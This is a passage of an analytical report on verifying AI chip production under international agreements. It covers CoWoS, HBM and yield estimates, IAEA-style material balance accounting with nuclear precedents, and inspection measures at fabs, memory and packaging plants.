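Forecasts of TSMC's packaging capacity rose as the company expanded. *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (Shilov, 2024) reported the company's own plan at the time. Later forecasts come from press reports and analysts, including the Taiwanese technology publisher DIGITIMES, TrendForce (*TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan*, 2024) and Nenni (*CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*). In June, TrendForce (2026) relayed a newer estimate from institutional investors.

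| Source | Date | TSMC capacity at the end of 2026 (CoWoS wafers a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov | May 2024 | 53,000–66,000, if growth starts from Nenni's figure for 2023 |
| TrendForce | December 2024 | 90,000 |
| Nenni | undated | 90,000–110,000 |
| DIGITIMES | June 2025 | 88,000 |
| TrendForce | June 2026 | 120,000–140,000 (for 2026, month not given) |

The figures from Zeng and Creative Strategies fall within the newest range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each analyst had counted machines independently, because such forecasts can rely on information from the same suppliers and investors.

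The June report forecasts that OSATs will add capacity for 50,000–60,000 wafers a month, which would bring the industry total close to 200,000. A verifier who watched only TSMC would then miss more than a quarter of that capacity.

Multiplying TSMC's year-end monthly rate by twelve would greatly overstate its capacity for 2025. At year-end, TSMC could package roughly 65,000–75,000 wafers a month. Twelve months at the midpoint would be 840,000 wafers, but Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia imply that TSMC's capacity for the year was only about 644,000. The investors cited in TrendForce's April report project about 1.3 million "units", presumably wafers, for 2026 and 2 million for 2027.

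Estimates of the HBM market are usually in dollars. Micron put the market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI estimates the market's size each quarter by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. Its estimate rises from $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $11.2 billion in the fourth.

Converting dollars into stacks requires a price, which Epoch AI puts in a general range of $10–20 per gigabyte. At $15, the 2025 market would equal about 65 million 36-gigabyte stacks, and the full price range gives 49 to 97 million. Eight stacks of this size provide the B300's 288 gigabytes. Real sales included smaller and cheaper stacks, so these figures measure memory, not the number of stacks shipped.

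In January 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of finished chips by model and quarter. For the third quarter of 2025, it estimated 541,000 B300s, with a 90% interval of 461,000 to 638,000. Google's TPUv7 was just entering production, and the estimate of 51,000 had a proportionally much wider interval of 24,000 to 78,000. Across all models, the estimates total 1.03 million Nvidia chips, 780,000 TPUs and 114,000 AMD chips.

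Estimates can change substantially when a company discloses its volumes. In March, Epoch AI replaced Trainium2 volumes inferred from Amazon's data centres with volumes Amazon had disclosed, and its total for the chip fell from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. The third-quarter figure fell from 575,000 in the January data to 290,000. With that correction, the four designers shipped about 2.2 million chips in the quarter.

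Computing capacity can also grow when the number of chips barely changes. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as the estimate for Google a year earlier. Because the newer chips are more powerful, their computing capacity was about 2 million H100-equivalents, up from 0.8 million. Koopmanschap and Barten confuse chips with H100-equivalents when they refer to 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which matches Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents.

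These figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*, TSMC expects demand for AI accelerator wafers in 2026 to reach 11 times the 2022 level, or growth of about 82% a year. A verifier who used last year's capacity could mistake ordinary expansion for a discrepancy.

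### Which input causes the most error

The table below shows the high end of the published range divided by the low end for each input separately.

| Input | Range | High ÷ low | Estimate affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM price per gigabyte | $10–20 | 2.0 | Memory |
| Logic die yield | 50–85% | 1.7 | Logic |
| 3-nanometre wafer price | $17,000–22,000 | 1.3 | Logic |
| CoWoS capacity, end of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month | 1.15 | Packaging |
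| CoWoS-S packaging yield | 95–99% | 1.04 | All three |

The HBM price has the widest range, but it matters only because outsiders count memory in dollars. An inspector with access to a supplier's shipping records could count stacks instead. Yield is harder to check, because even inside the plant a verifier has to trust the test log or repeat some of the tests. Yield is probably the most important uncertainty in estimating output from wafer starts, although the 50–85% range covers dies of many sizes and would be narrower for a known design.

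How much the yield error matters depends on which component is scarce. In the invented month above, raising the share of usable dies from 44% to 71% left output unchanged because there weren't enough CoWoS wafers. The important uncertainties were packaging capacity and the number of packages per wafer. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that packaging and memory, rather than logic wafers, usually limited AI chip production in 2025.

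### Why packaging and memory give tighter limits

A calculation with the 2025 supply illustrates how loose the logic limit is. It assumes that every supplier worked only on the example chip, which has two 814 mm² dies and 288 gigabytes of HBM. It uses the 44% yield and ignores packaging losses.

| Component | Supply in 2025 | Chips it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 3.83 million advanced wafers | 53 million |
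| CoWoS | 644,000 wafers | 9.0 million |
| HBM | $35 billion, at $15 per gigabyte | 8.1 million |

Logic capacity would have been enough for about six times as many chips as packaging or memory capacity. Most of it went to other products. Apple alone probably used more of TSMC's 3-nanometre-family capacity than the four AI designers combined, according to Epoch AI. A verifier who compared total wafer capacity with AI chip sales would therefore find a huge surplus even if every fab operator was honest, much as IFPI found with Taiwan's disc plants.

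The logic limit still matters in the longer term because a foundry could move lines from phone chips to AI chips, and its customers could store the dies until more packaging became available. The packaging and memory limits would not cover a chip with ordinary memory and simpler packaging, which a designer might build despite its lower performance.

Borecraft expects AP8, a former display factory that TSMC converted for packaging, to exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. At 14 packages per wafer, 40,000 wafers would be enough for 560,000 of the example chips a month before losses. Making that many would require about 1.1 million good dies a month, the output of roughly 40,000 logic wafers at the 44% yield, and about 4.5 million HBM stacks.

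Three months at that rate would use about 65% of the world's HBM supply in the fourth quarter of 2025, or some $7.3 billion of memory at $15 per gigabyte. HBM suppliers would notice such a large customer. If their records showed that AP8 had received only half the stacks it needed for that rate, and the plant had none in storage, it could have finished at most 280,000 of these chips a month, even if its machines could package more.

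## From a gap in the accounts to evidence of hidden output

A capacity limit is the most a plant could have made, so an operator can stay within it and still report less than the plant produced. To find hidden output, a verifier has to account for everything that entered the plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long experience of this work, and its inspectors have visited nuclear plants since 1962. Inspectors under an international agreement on AI could keep similar accounts for chip plants. Export controllers could do the same calculations, but only with records that companies hand over.

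### The material balance

The inspector chooses an area of the plant and a period between two stocktakes, then calculates:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg. Its books imply that 250 kg remains. If the closing stocktake finds 242 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for. IAEA (2022) defines the significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive.

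The missing 8 kg may be only measurement error. Random errors vary from one measurement to the next and partly cancel when inspectors repeat the measurement. A systematic error, such as one from a scale that always reads low, stays the same however often they repeat it. The IAEA combines both kinds into a standard deviation for the whole balance, written here as σ. It expects a σ of about 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants and 1% at plutonium reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium. The figure for separate waste stores is 25%.

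The inspector then decides how large a gap should raise an alarm. Lowering this threshold raises both the detection probability, which is the chance of catching a real diversion of a given size, and the false alarm probability, which is the chance of an alarm at a plant that has diverted nothing.

Timeliness means detecting a diversion before the material can be used. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn pure plutonium compounds into metal bomb parts in one to three weeks, but would need one to three months if the plutonium was still in spent fuel. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) gives the corresponding detection goals as one month and three months. The agency accepted its first numerical goals in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving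 Timely Detection*.

### Why reliable detection takes about 3.3 standard deviations

If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the measured gap at an honest plant varies around zero and exceeds 1.645σ only 5% of the time. An inspector who accepts a 5% false alarm rate therefore sets the threshold at 1.645σ.

If the operator removes exactly that amount, the measured gap will fall below the threshold half the time. For a 95% chance of detection, the true loss has to be another 1.645σ higher:

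smallest reliably detected loss = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

Lyman, a critic of IAEA safeguards at the Union of Concerned Scientists, cites a 1990 calculation for Japan's large Rokkasho reprocessing plant. With an error of 1% and one stocktake a year, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. Under the formula, a diversion would have to reach 246 kg to raise the alarm 95% of the time, although a measured gap of 123 kg would be enough to raise it. This differs slightly from Lyman's reading, which treats 246 kg as the amount a diversion must exceed before inspectors could be 95% certain that one had occurred.

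Lyman also argues that inspectors should tolerate more false alarms to catch smaller diversions. Better measurement would help more. Raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% lowers the detectable loss by about a quarter, from 3.29σ to 2.49σ, whereas halving the measurement error would halve the detectable loss. At the 1% false alarm rate that the IAEA gives as an example, the detectable loss is 3.97σ.

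Even with a low false alarm rate, most alarms may be false if cheating is rare. Suppose inspectors check 100 plants and one is hiding enough output to be reliably detected. At a 5% false alarm rate, they should expect about five false alarms and one true one.

### The missing plutonium at Tokai-mura

In January 2003, Japan's government announced that the reprocessing plant at Tokai-mura had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977 (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). This was about 25 significant quantities and nearly 3% of the plutonium the plant had handled. The expected amount was an estimate, because plutonium forms inside fuel while a reactor is running.

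The government had explained most of the gap by April, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). It attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to discarded fuel tubes, which left 59 kg unaccounted for. The science ministry denied that anyone had removed plutonium and said that the IAEA had endorsed its findings.

Inspectors had found signs of the waste problem years earlier. In 1996, the IAEA and Japan agreed to randomly sample the liquid waste, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The results, which reached the Japanese authorities in 1998, differed from the operator's declarations. The operator then improved how it measured plutonium in the waste. The IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, but Lyman questioned how the government could give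 such precise figures for plutonium in waste and fuel tubes.

A lasting measurement bias explains the remaining 59 kg better than random error does. The 59 kg was about 0.8% of the plutonium handled, less than the 1% error expected in a single balance, but independent errors should partly cancel over 25 years. If each year's balance had an independent error of 1%, the standard deviation of the total would be only about 15 kg. The total alone was not enough to tell a lasting bias from a slow diversion, which is why the waste samples mattered.

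Lyman describes a similar problem at a plutonium fuel factory on the same site. By 1994, its accounts were short by about 69 kg, and much of the missing material was powder stuck inside the equipment. The instrument that measured this powder had an uncertainty of about 15%, too high to rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the gap was below 10 kg.

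A real loss can also go unnoticed for months. At the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. Accounting staff noticed an anomaly in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. They were still the first to notice, because several safety indicators had malfunctioned.

### Accounts for wafers, dies and packages

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes that data centres submit inventories of their chips and other hardware, modelled on the lists that nuclear plants give the IAEA. It rates the proposal's feasibility as low for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand the reports. Accounts for chip plants under an international agreement would face the same obstacle.

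A chip verifier would need a separate balance for each stage of production.

| Account | Opening stock plus inputs | Outputs plus closing stock |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Wafers in process, wafer starts | Finished wafers, rejected wafers, wafers still in process |
| Dies | Unpackaged dies, candidates on finished wafers | Dies sent for packaging, scrapped dies, dies still in stock |
| Packages | Stored packages, newly assembled packages | Packages shipped, failed packages, packages still in stock |

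The two sides of each account are equal if the records are complete, but none of these accounts covers a plant that a state has kept secret. Baker notes that an earlier IAEA system, designed around declared nuclear facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

A balanced account can also be false. In the hypothetical month below, a fab finishes 10,000 wafers with 63 candidate dies each. Its true yield is 70%, but the operator declares 65% and secretly keeps the undeclared good dies.

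| Entry | Declared dies | Actual dies |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Candidates on finished wafers | 630,000 | 630,000 |
| Sent for packaging | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Scrapped | 220,500 | 189,000 |
| Secretly removed | 0 | 31,500 |
| Closing stock | 49,500 | 49,500 |

Both columns balance exactly because the operator has added the stolen dies to the scrap figure. The IAEA warns that operators can do the same with nuclear waste, adjusting an unverified discard until the material unaccounted for reaches any value they want. The verifier therefore needs an independent estimate of the yield or a way to check the scrap.

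### How many dies a false yield could hide

At 10,000 wafers a month, the illustrative fab produces 7.56 million candidate dies a year. Understating the yield by five percentage points hides 378,000 good dies, enough for 189,000 chips with two logic dies each.

Suppose the verifier can estimate the number of good dies with a standard deviation of 1% of candidates, or 75,600 dies. The alarm threshold is then about 124,000 missing dies, and the smallest loss the verifier would reliably detect is about 249,000. The five-point lie would hide far more than that, so the verifier would almost certainly detect it. A two-point lie would hide 151,200 dies and trigger the alarm only about 64% of the time.

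Keeping the error to 1% probably requires access to the plant. Published yields vary so widely that an outside analyst's estimate might have a standard deviation of five points. The smallest loss that could be reliably detected would then be 1.24 million dies. An export controller relying on public estimates would probably miss the five-point lie, which would raise an alarm only about a quarter of the time.

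The 249,000 figure also assumes that the same error affects every month. If each month had its own independent error of 1%, the errors would partly cancel over the year, and the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would fall to about 72,000 dies. Inspectors would have to show that the errors were independent before relying on the lower figure. A test machine that always misjudged one type of defect would produce the same bias every month, much like the bias in the waste measurements at Tokai.

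Monthly balances would speed up detection. The five-point lie hides 31,500 dies in its first month, and a monthly balance can reliably detect a loss of about 20,700 or more. On Epoch AI's timings, the dies on a finished wafer are running in a data centre in under six months, so stolen dies could already be in use before an annual balance is done. But twelve monthly tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would give an honest plant a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Lowering the rate to 1% would cut that chance to 11% and raise the smallest reliably detectable monthly loss to about 25,000 dies, which is still below 31,500.

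An AI agreement would also have to define a significant quantity of chips. If negotiators chose 100,000 two-die chips, inspectors would need to detect a loss of 200,000 dies. To do so, they would need to keep the annual error to about 0.8% of candidates or less, so even the 1% in this example would be too high.

### Counting dies and checking scrap

Inspectors have to measure bulk material, such as plutonium in a tank, but they can count separate objects such as dies. The IAEA expects no material unaccounted for in an area that handles only individually identified items, so any gap there calls for an investigation. The agency treats even separate objects such as fuel pellets as bulk material when a plant doesn't identify each one.

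While a die is still on the wafer, its wafer number and position uniquely identify it. Inspectors can also count the candidate dies on a wafer exactly, whereas the plutonium entering Tokai had to be estimated. After cutting, the plant would have to keep each die linked to its original position, because loose, unlabelled dies would be hard to tell apart, much like pellets in a box.

If inspectors had access to individual test results, they could count passes and failures instead of relying on the yield estimate. They would then have to check that the failed dies were real and had stayed in the plant. Under an agreement, the operator could hold all rejected dies in sealed storage until an inspector arrived. The inspector would count them, retest a random sample and watch the plant destroy the whole batch.

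If the operator had taken 31,500 dies and left the boxes short, the count would reveal it. The operator might instead fill the gaps with blank silicon or worthless dies. The IAEA's formula gives the number of items that an inspector should sample to find at least one such substitute:

sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items in the batch, D is the number of substitutes, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. If 31,500 of the 220,500 dies declared as scrap are substitutes, the inspector needs to test 21 dies to keep the chance of missing them all to 5%. With 1,000 substitutes, the sample grows to 660. A loss of 1,000 dies a month is 12,000 a year, about a twentieth of the smallest loss the yield estimate could reliably detect.

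The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses the dies at random and recognises every substitute. Testing errors complicate the second assumption, since a die that narrowly failed its first test might pass the next. Suppose 1% of honestly rejected dies pass a second test. A sample of 200 would then contain about two working dies by chance, but about 29 if a seventh of the batch were good dies hidden there for later collection. The inspector can distinguish these cases if earlier retests have established the normal pass rate.

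If inspectors did not watch the rejected dies being destroyed, an operator could pass the inspection and then recover the good ones. The IAEA similarly ends safeguards on nuclear material only when the material has been used up, has been diluted beyond use or is practically irrecoverable. Inspectors would have to keep the rejected dies in sight from sampling until they are shredded.

The definition of scrap could matter more than false test results. At 10,000 wafers a month, the earlier yield example would give about 170,000 imperfect but usable dies, more than five times as many as an operator could hide by understating yield by five percentage points. An operator who counted only perfect dies as good could write off the rest as scrap without falsifying any tests. The agreement should therefore require the operator to account for every die until the plant packages or destroys it.

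### False tests, rework and stored dies

The IAEA distinguishes two ways of hiding a diversion. An operator can keep accurate records and hope that measurement error will mask the loss, or can falsify the records so that no gap appears. A statistical test of the material balance can catch the first method if the loss is large enough. Inspectors have to compare the records with the material itself to catch the second.

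In a fab, the operator could set the test equipment to reject good dies. The test log would then match the number of dies in the scrap boxes, so inspectors who checked the paperwork would find nothing wrong. Retesting the rejected dies on equipment that the inspectors control could expose the deception before the dies disappeared.

An operator could also leave whole wafers out of the records. Blank wafers bought, minus any net increase in stock, should equal wafer starts plus blanks broken or used for tests. Inspectors could check the number bought against the supplier's records, but they would miss any wafers from an undeclared supplier.

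Rework creates gaps that can look suspicious at an honest plant. If a fab repeats a step on a wafer, a count of machine operations will exceed the number of wafers. A die that fails once and later passes could appear as both scrap and output. Recording each die's history under one ID and counting only its final status would prevent this double counting. The histories would also let inspectors look for dies that changed status unusually often.

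Stocks of unpackaged dies are harder to check because they take up little space. At a typical wafer thickness of about 0.8 mm, the 378,000 large dies hidden in a year would contain about a quarter of a cubic metre of silicon, excluding trays and packing. Honest companies keep such stocks too, so inspectors need stock lists from the fab, the packaging plant and any warehouse between them.

The stocktakes should happen at the same time. Otherwise an operator could show a box of dies at the fab on Monday and move it to the packaging plant to be counted again on Thursday. The IAEA calls this borrowing and uses simultaneous inspections to prevent it. Inspectors can also compare what one site reports shipping with what the next reports receiving. If dies are individually identified, the two counts should match exactly once inspectors allow for dies in transit.

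### Comparing memory bought with packages shipped

Hidden dies still need memory to become AI chips of the usual design. The verifier can therefore check a packaging plant's declared output with another balance:

unexplained HBM = opening stock + HBM bought − HBM in shipped packages − HBM in failed packages − closing stock

Suppose the illustrative fab sends 400,000 dies a month to one packaging plant, which puts two dies and eight HBM stacks in each chip. Before packaging losses, a year's declared output is 2.4 million chips, which need 19.2 million stacks. Packaging the 378,000 hidden dies there too would take another 1.5 million stacks, about 8% more.

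Outside estimates of world HBM supply are far too uncertain to reveal that increase. HBM suppliers' delivery records for this plant would show it much more clearly, and they would be independent of the foundry's records.

The operator could hide some of the memory by exaggerating packaging losses. If 1% of packages failed but the operator reported 5%, the difference would free about 768,000 stacks, enough for 96,000 chips. This is the same method as misreporting yield, but at a later stage of production, so inspectors should also examine failed packages and witness their destruction. A failed package is easier to check than a missing one, because the inspector can open it and look for the dies and memory.

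Memory bought before the accounts began could also supply hidden production. Samsung's estimated shipments to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone would be enough for about 875,000 chips with eight memory stacks each, although older stacks may hold less data. Inspectors would need to count such stockpiles when an agreement began.

The check also fails if the operator sends the stolen dies and extra memory to a different packaging plant, because the first plant's memory account would still balance. To find the extra memory, inspectors would need every HBM supplier's delivery records for all customers.

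## Inspecting chip plants

Inspectors can retest rejected dies or count memory stacks only if they have the right to enter a plant. No international body currently has that right at chip plants. The measures below come from proposals for international agreements on AI and from experience with missile, chemical and nuclear plants. An export-control agency could demand some of the same records as a licence condition, but it would need a foreign government's consent to station inspectors in that country's fabs.

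Baker gives the most detailed plan, though he offers it to show that inspections could work, not as a policy recommendation. He matches each measure to a way of hiding chips. If a fab lists its machines honestly but under-reports its output, instruments on the machines, checks on purchases and monitoring at the gates could expose the difference. To find undeclared machines, inspectors would search the plant, compare the building with its plans, and again use purchase records and gate checks.

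### Layout and machines

The operator first declares the plant's layout, the purpose of each room and every chip-making machine. Inspectors then compare the plans with the building, a step the IAEA calls design information verification. A room with far more power and ventilation than its declared use requires would deserve closer inspection. This work is easiest during construction, before machines and pipes cover the walls. The IAEA also issues guidelines for designing nuclear plants that are easier and cheaper to inspect, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper contains a full draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans.

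Next, inspectors count the lithography machines. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating a plant's maximum chip output from this count or from the plant's floor area. The machine count is the better measure, because two fabs of the same size can hold very different equipment. An EUV machine is roughly as big as a bus, so an operator could hardly move one out of sight during a visit. Inspectors could also check its serial number against ASML's delivery records.

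Counting only EUV machines would miss some Chinese fabs, which make AI chips with older lithography machines by exposing the same layer several times. Inspectors would have to count the older machines too. These are harder to trace because there are many more of them and ASML is not the only supplier.

Machines also have to stay in the accounts after a plant retires them. Baker proposes that inspectors watch them being destroyed, or that the owner store them until they are obsolete. Storage makes sense for AI chips, which are typically useful for only a few years, but much less so for lithography machines, which can make chips for far longer. Under the draft agreement, a plant that closes or changes its use stays under monitoring until inspectors have overseen the closure or conversion.

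### Counting wafers inside the fab

Baker suggests putting instruments on the chip-making machines, or on their power supply, to measure production. If a fab declares 10,000 wafer starts a month and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, its EUV machines should perform about 200,000 exposures a month. If the instruments record 220,000, the fab either repeated many exposures or processed about 1,000 undeclared wafers.

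The fab's own records can help distinguish these explanations. Wafers travel between machines in sealed carriers that hold up to 25, and software logs the route of each batch, or lot. An inspector could pick a carrier on the factory floor and ask for its history. A repeated exposure would appear as the same lot passing through the same step twice, while an undeclared wafer would have no history or a false one. The history could also reveal an undeclared machine if a wafer has clearly gone through a step that no declared machine recorded.

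Lot records also show which design is on each wafer, which inspectors need to know in a fab that makes both phone chips and AI chips. Inspectors can check the record against the mask, the plate whose pattern the lithography machine projects onto the wafer. They would usually need only to read the mask's identification number, not examine the circuit itself.

None of these checks would catch an operator who processed the declared number of wafers but lied about the yield. Inspectors would also need access to the test floor and the rejected dies to detect this.

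A fab's purchases provide a separate check on its wafer count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that tracking raw materials and components would take one to three years to set up. They also doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. That is a fair objection to tracking the world's blank wafers, most of which become other products, but it matters less at a single fab, where the number of blanks delivered limits how many wafers the fab can have processed. Baker would go further and might also place cameras and gate monitors at the plants of the most centralised suppliers, with ASML the obvious candidate.

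### Gates, interviews and surprise visits

In portal monitoring, inspectors look for undeclared chips leaving the fab and for machines, machine parts and building materials coming in. The incoming items are much easier to spot, because a lithography machine arrives in a convoy of trucks, while a worker could carry out a valuable quantity of dies in a bag.

In the earlier example, an operator who understated yield by five percentage points hid 31,500 large dies a month. Those dies would contain about 20 litres of silicon and weigh just under 50 kg. At the 70% yield used there, one carrier of 25 wafers would hold about 1,100 good dies, enough for 550 two-die chips. Gate monitors would therefore have to check every bag and parcel as well as every truck. They would also need to open or weigh declared shipments, since the easiest way to remove extra wafers may be to pack them with legal ones.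 A 300 mm wafer weighs about 125 grams, so an ordinary scale should detect an extra one.

Employees may know about hidden production that no instrument has recorded. Baker would give inspectors broad authority to interview staff and collect tips. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state could prevent employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews. If inspectors routinely interview many people, anyone who reports something is harder to identify. Financial rewards could also encourage reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received a total of $83 million after a $415 million settlement. A reward that large might persuade an engineer to speak, but it would not protect the engineer's family from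 a hostile government.

Short-notice visits limit how much an operator can hide before inspectors arrive. A leading-edge wafer typically spends around three months in the fab, so the operator can't start and finish undeclared wafers between two monthly visits and would have to hide them by moving or relabelling them. Baker recommends visits at random times. His plan for data centres also has inspectors guard the exits of rooms they have not yet searched, which would make sense in a fab too.

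Packaging is faster, so the timing of visits matters more at packaging plants. Suppose a plant packages undeclared dies during one week in every four. A visit on a random day has a 25% chance of falling in one of those weeks, and with six such visits a year, the chance that at least one does is 82%. If the plant knows the dates in advance, all six visits might miss the undeclared work.

To inspect an undeclared site, inspectors would need a challenge inspection, which a state can request if it suspects a violation. They would also need to know where to look. Baker reviews four countries where the IAEA investigated undeclared nuclear facilities and finds that in Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In the fourth, Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. But intelligence agencies do not always share what they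 know. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that revealing a violation can also reveal the source or method that uncovered it.

Baker counts at least five layers of defence, some of them at data centres, against a large secret stock of AI chips. He judges that four measures together could detect each attempted violation at least 90% of the time: production instruments, the combined checks for undeclared machines, inspections to confirm that declared chips are still in place, and a waiting period before old chips are destroyed. Nobody has tested this figure at a fab. It is a tentative judgement based on similar methods in nuclear arms control, where inspectors did not have to look for objects as small as chips.

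### HBM and packaging plants

Baker's plan covers cutting-edge fabs and their suppliers but does not discuss HBM or packaging plants separately. The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues covers both, with monitoring that runs from the production of logic dies and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly. The table below applies Baker's measures to the three main kinds of plant.

| Measure | Escape route | Logic fab | HBM plant | Packaging plant |
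|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout check and machine count | Undeclared machines | Lithography machines | Machines that stack memory dies | Machines that join dies and HBM to the interposer |
| Production instruments and lot records | Under-reported output | Wafers exposed, and their designs | Stacks completed and tested | Packages assembled and tested |
| Purchase checks | Under-reported output, undeclared machines | Blank wafers and machines | Memory wafers and stacking machines | Logic dies, HBM and interposers |
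| Portal monitoring | Under-reported output, undeclared machines | Wafers and dies leaving | Stacks leaving | Finished packages and unused parts leaving |
| Interviews and short-notice visits | Under-reported output, undeclared machines | Production and test staff | Stacking and test staff | Assembly, test and warehouse staff |

An HBM plant may also make ordinary DRAM, so inspectors would learn most where the manufacturer stacks the memory dies, and they could skip much of the memory fab. But memory dies made for HBM might leave the plant unstacked, so the gate monitors would have to account for those as well.

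Packaging plants may be the best place to begin inspections. They receive dies and HBM from companies that keep their own delivery records, and assemble these into finished chips that can carry serial numbers. An inspector there also sees dies from several fabs. But packaging inspectors can't find dies that never arrive, so a logic fab under the same agreement would still need its own inspectors.

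### What inspectors saw at missile and chemical plants

The closest precedent for monitoring a factory's gates is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The treaty allowed up to 30 inspectors at each site for up to thirteen years.

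Votkinsk posed much the same problem as a fab that makes both phone chips and AI chips. The plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar-looking first stage. Scher and colleagues write that inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle big enough to carry a relevant missile and, in some cases, x-ray it. The treaty's inspection rules also let them look inside up to eight missile canisters a year.

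The monitors could not enter the plant, so they did not see design work or the production of parts. They also could not see missiles made elsewhere. Baker reports that the two countries eliminated more than 2,600 missiles under the treaty, but gate monitoring was only one of the ways they checked compliance. After gate monitoring ended, Russia developed a banned missile. The United States accused Russia of the violation about five years after development began. Five years after that, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, and Baker concludes that the violation was probably discovered before it gave Russia a substantial strategic advantage. A five-year delay would be much more damaging with AI chips, because their owner could have used them for most of their working lives by then.

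The other important difference is that chips are much smaller than missiles. A guard at Votkinsk could ignore a passenger car, which is too small to hold a missile but could hold many chips. Scher and colleagues add that a chip's function is harder to judge from the outside than a missile's, so gate checks at a fab would depend on lot records and tests.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides more experience of inspecting commercial plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by the threat they pose, and inspects factories that make or use them. On a typical visit, according to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors tour the plant, agree on a detailed plan, examine the site and then review its records. The OPCW carried out 241 such inspections in 2019.

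The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the burden of inspections on companies. At plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, an inspection may last up to 96 hours, and the host state gets at least 48 hours' notice. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which have large commercial uses, the limit is 24 hours and the notice is at least 120 hours. A chip agreement that copied the 120-hour notice would lose most of the value of surprise, because a fab could easily move undeclared dies in five days.

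The convention also allows a challenge inspection of any site in a member state, declared or not, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The host may protect secrets through managed access, which lets it remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present. It can also ask inspectors to enter only a limited number of buildings, which they choose at random. A host that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means.

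Routine chemical inspections could not reveal a plant that a state had left off its declaration. Challenge inspections were meant to find such plants, but no member state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Managed access also works better for detecting a banned chemical than for counting dies. Inspectors can test a sample for the chemical without learning the manufacturer's whole recipe. A chip inspector usually wants to know how many dies the plant made, and a covered display or restricted record might conceal the missing ones.

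### How the proposals differ

The AI proposals agree that fabs are a good place to inspect, but they differ on what inspectors should do there. Wasil and colleagues would have them estimate the number of chips and examine samples, some of them partway through production, for any hardware features that an agreement requires. Harack and colleagues put more weight on checking that the hardware matches its approved design and contains no hidden means of evading the rules. An agreement would need this design review if it relied on chips to report their own location or use, but not if it only limited the number of chips.

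Harack and colleagues also argue that a verifier can roughly estimate how much secret production a state could be hiding, because money and skilled people committed to known plants are not available for hidden ones. The estimate would be very rough for a country as large as China or the United States.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as "high" and estimate that these measures would take less than a year to design and implement. The measures include inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and staff interviews. The rating means that they know of no major technological obstacle. In giving it, they also assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They have low confidence in most of their estimates.

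*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technological readiness of fab inspections as only "medium", meaning they would take significant effort to put into practice. It gives a "high" rating to verifying that a fab has shut down, because satellite images and electricity monitoring can confirm it. The two ratings use different scales, so they don't directly contradict each other. The "medium" rating seems a better guide to the whole set of checks described here, since nobody has yet built or tested the instruments and procedures for a working fab.

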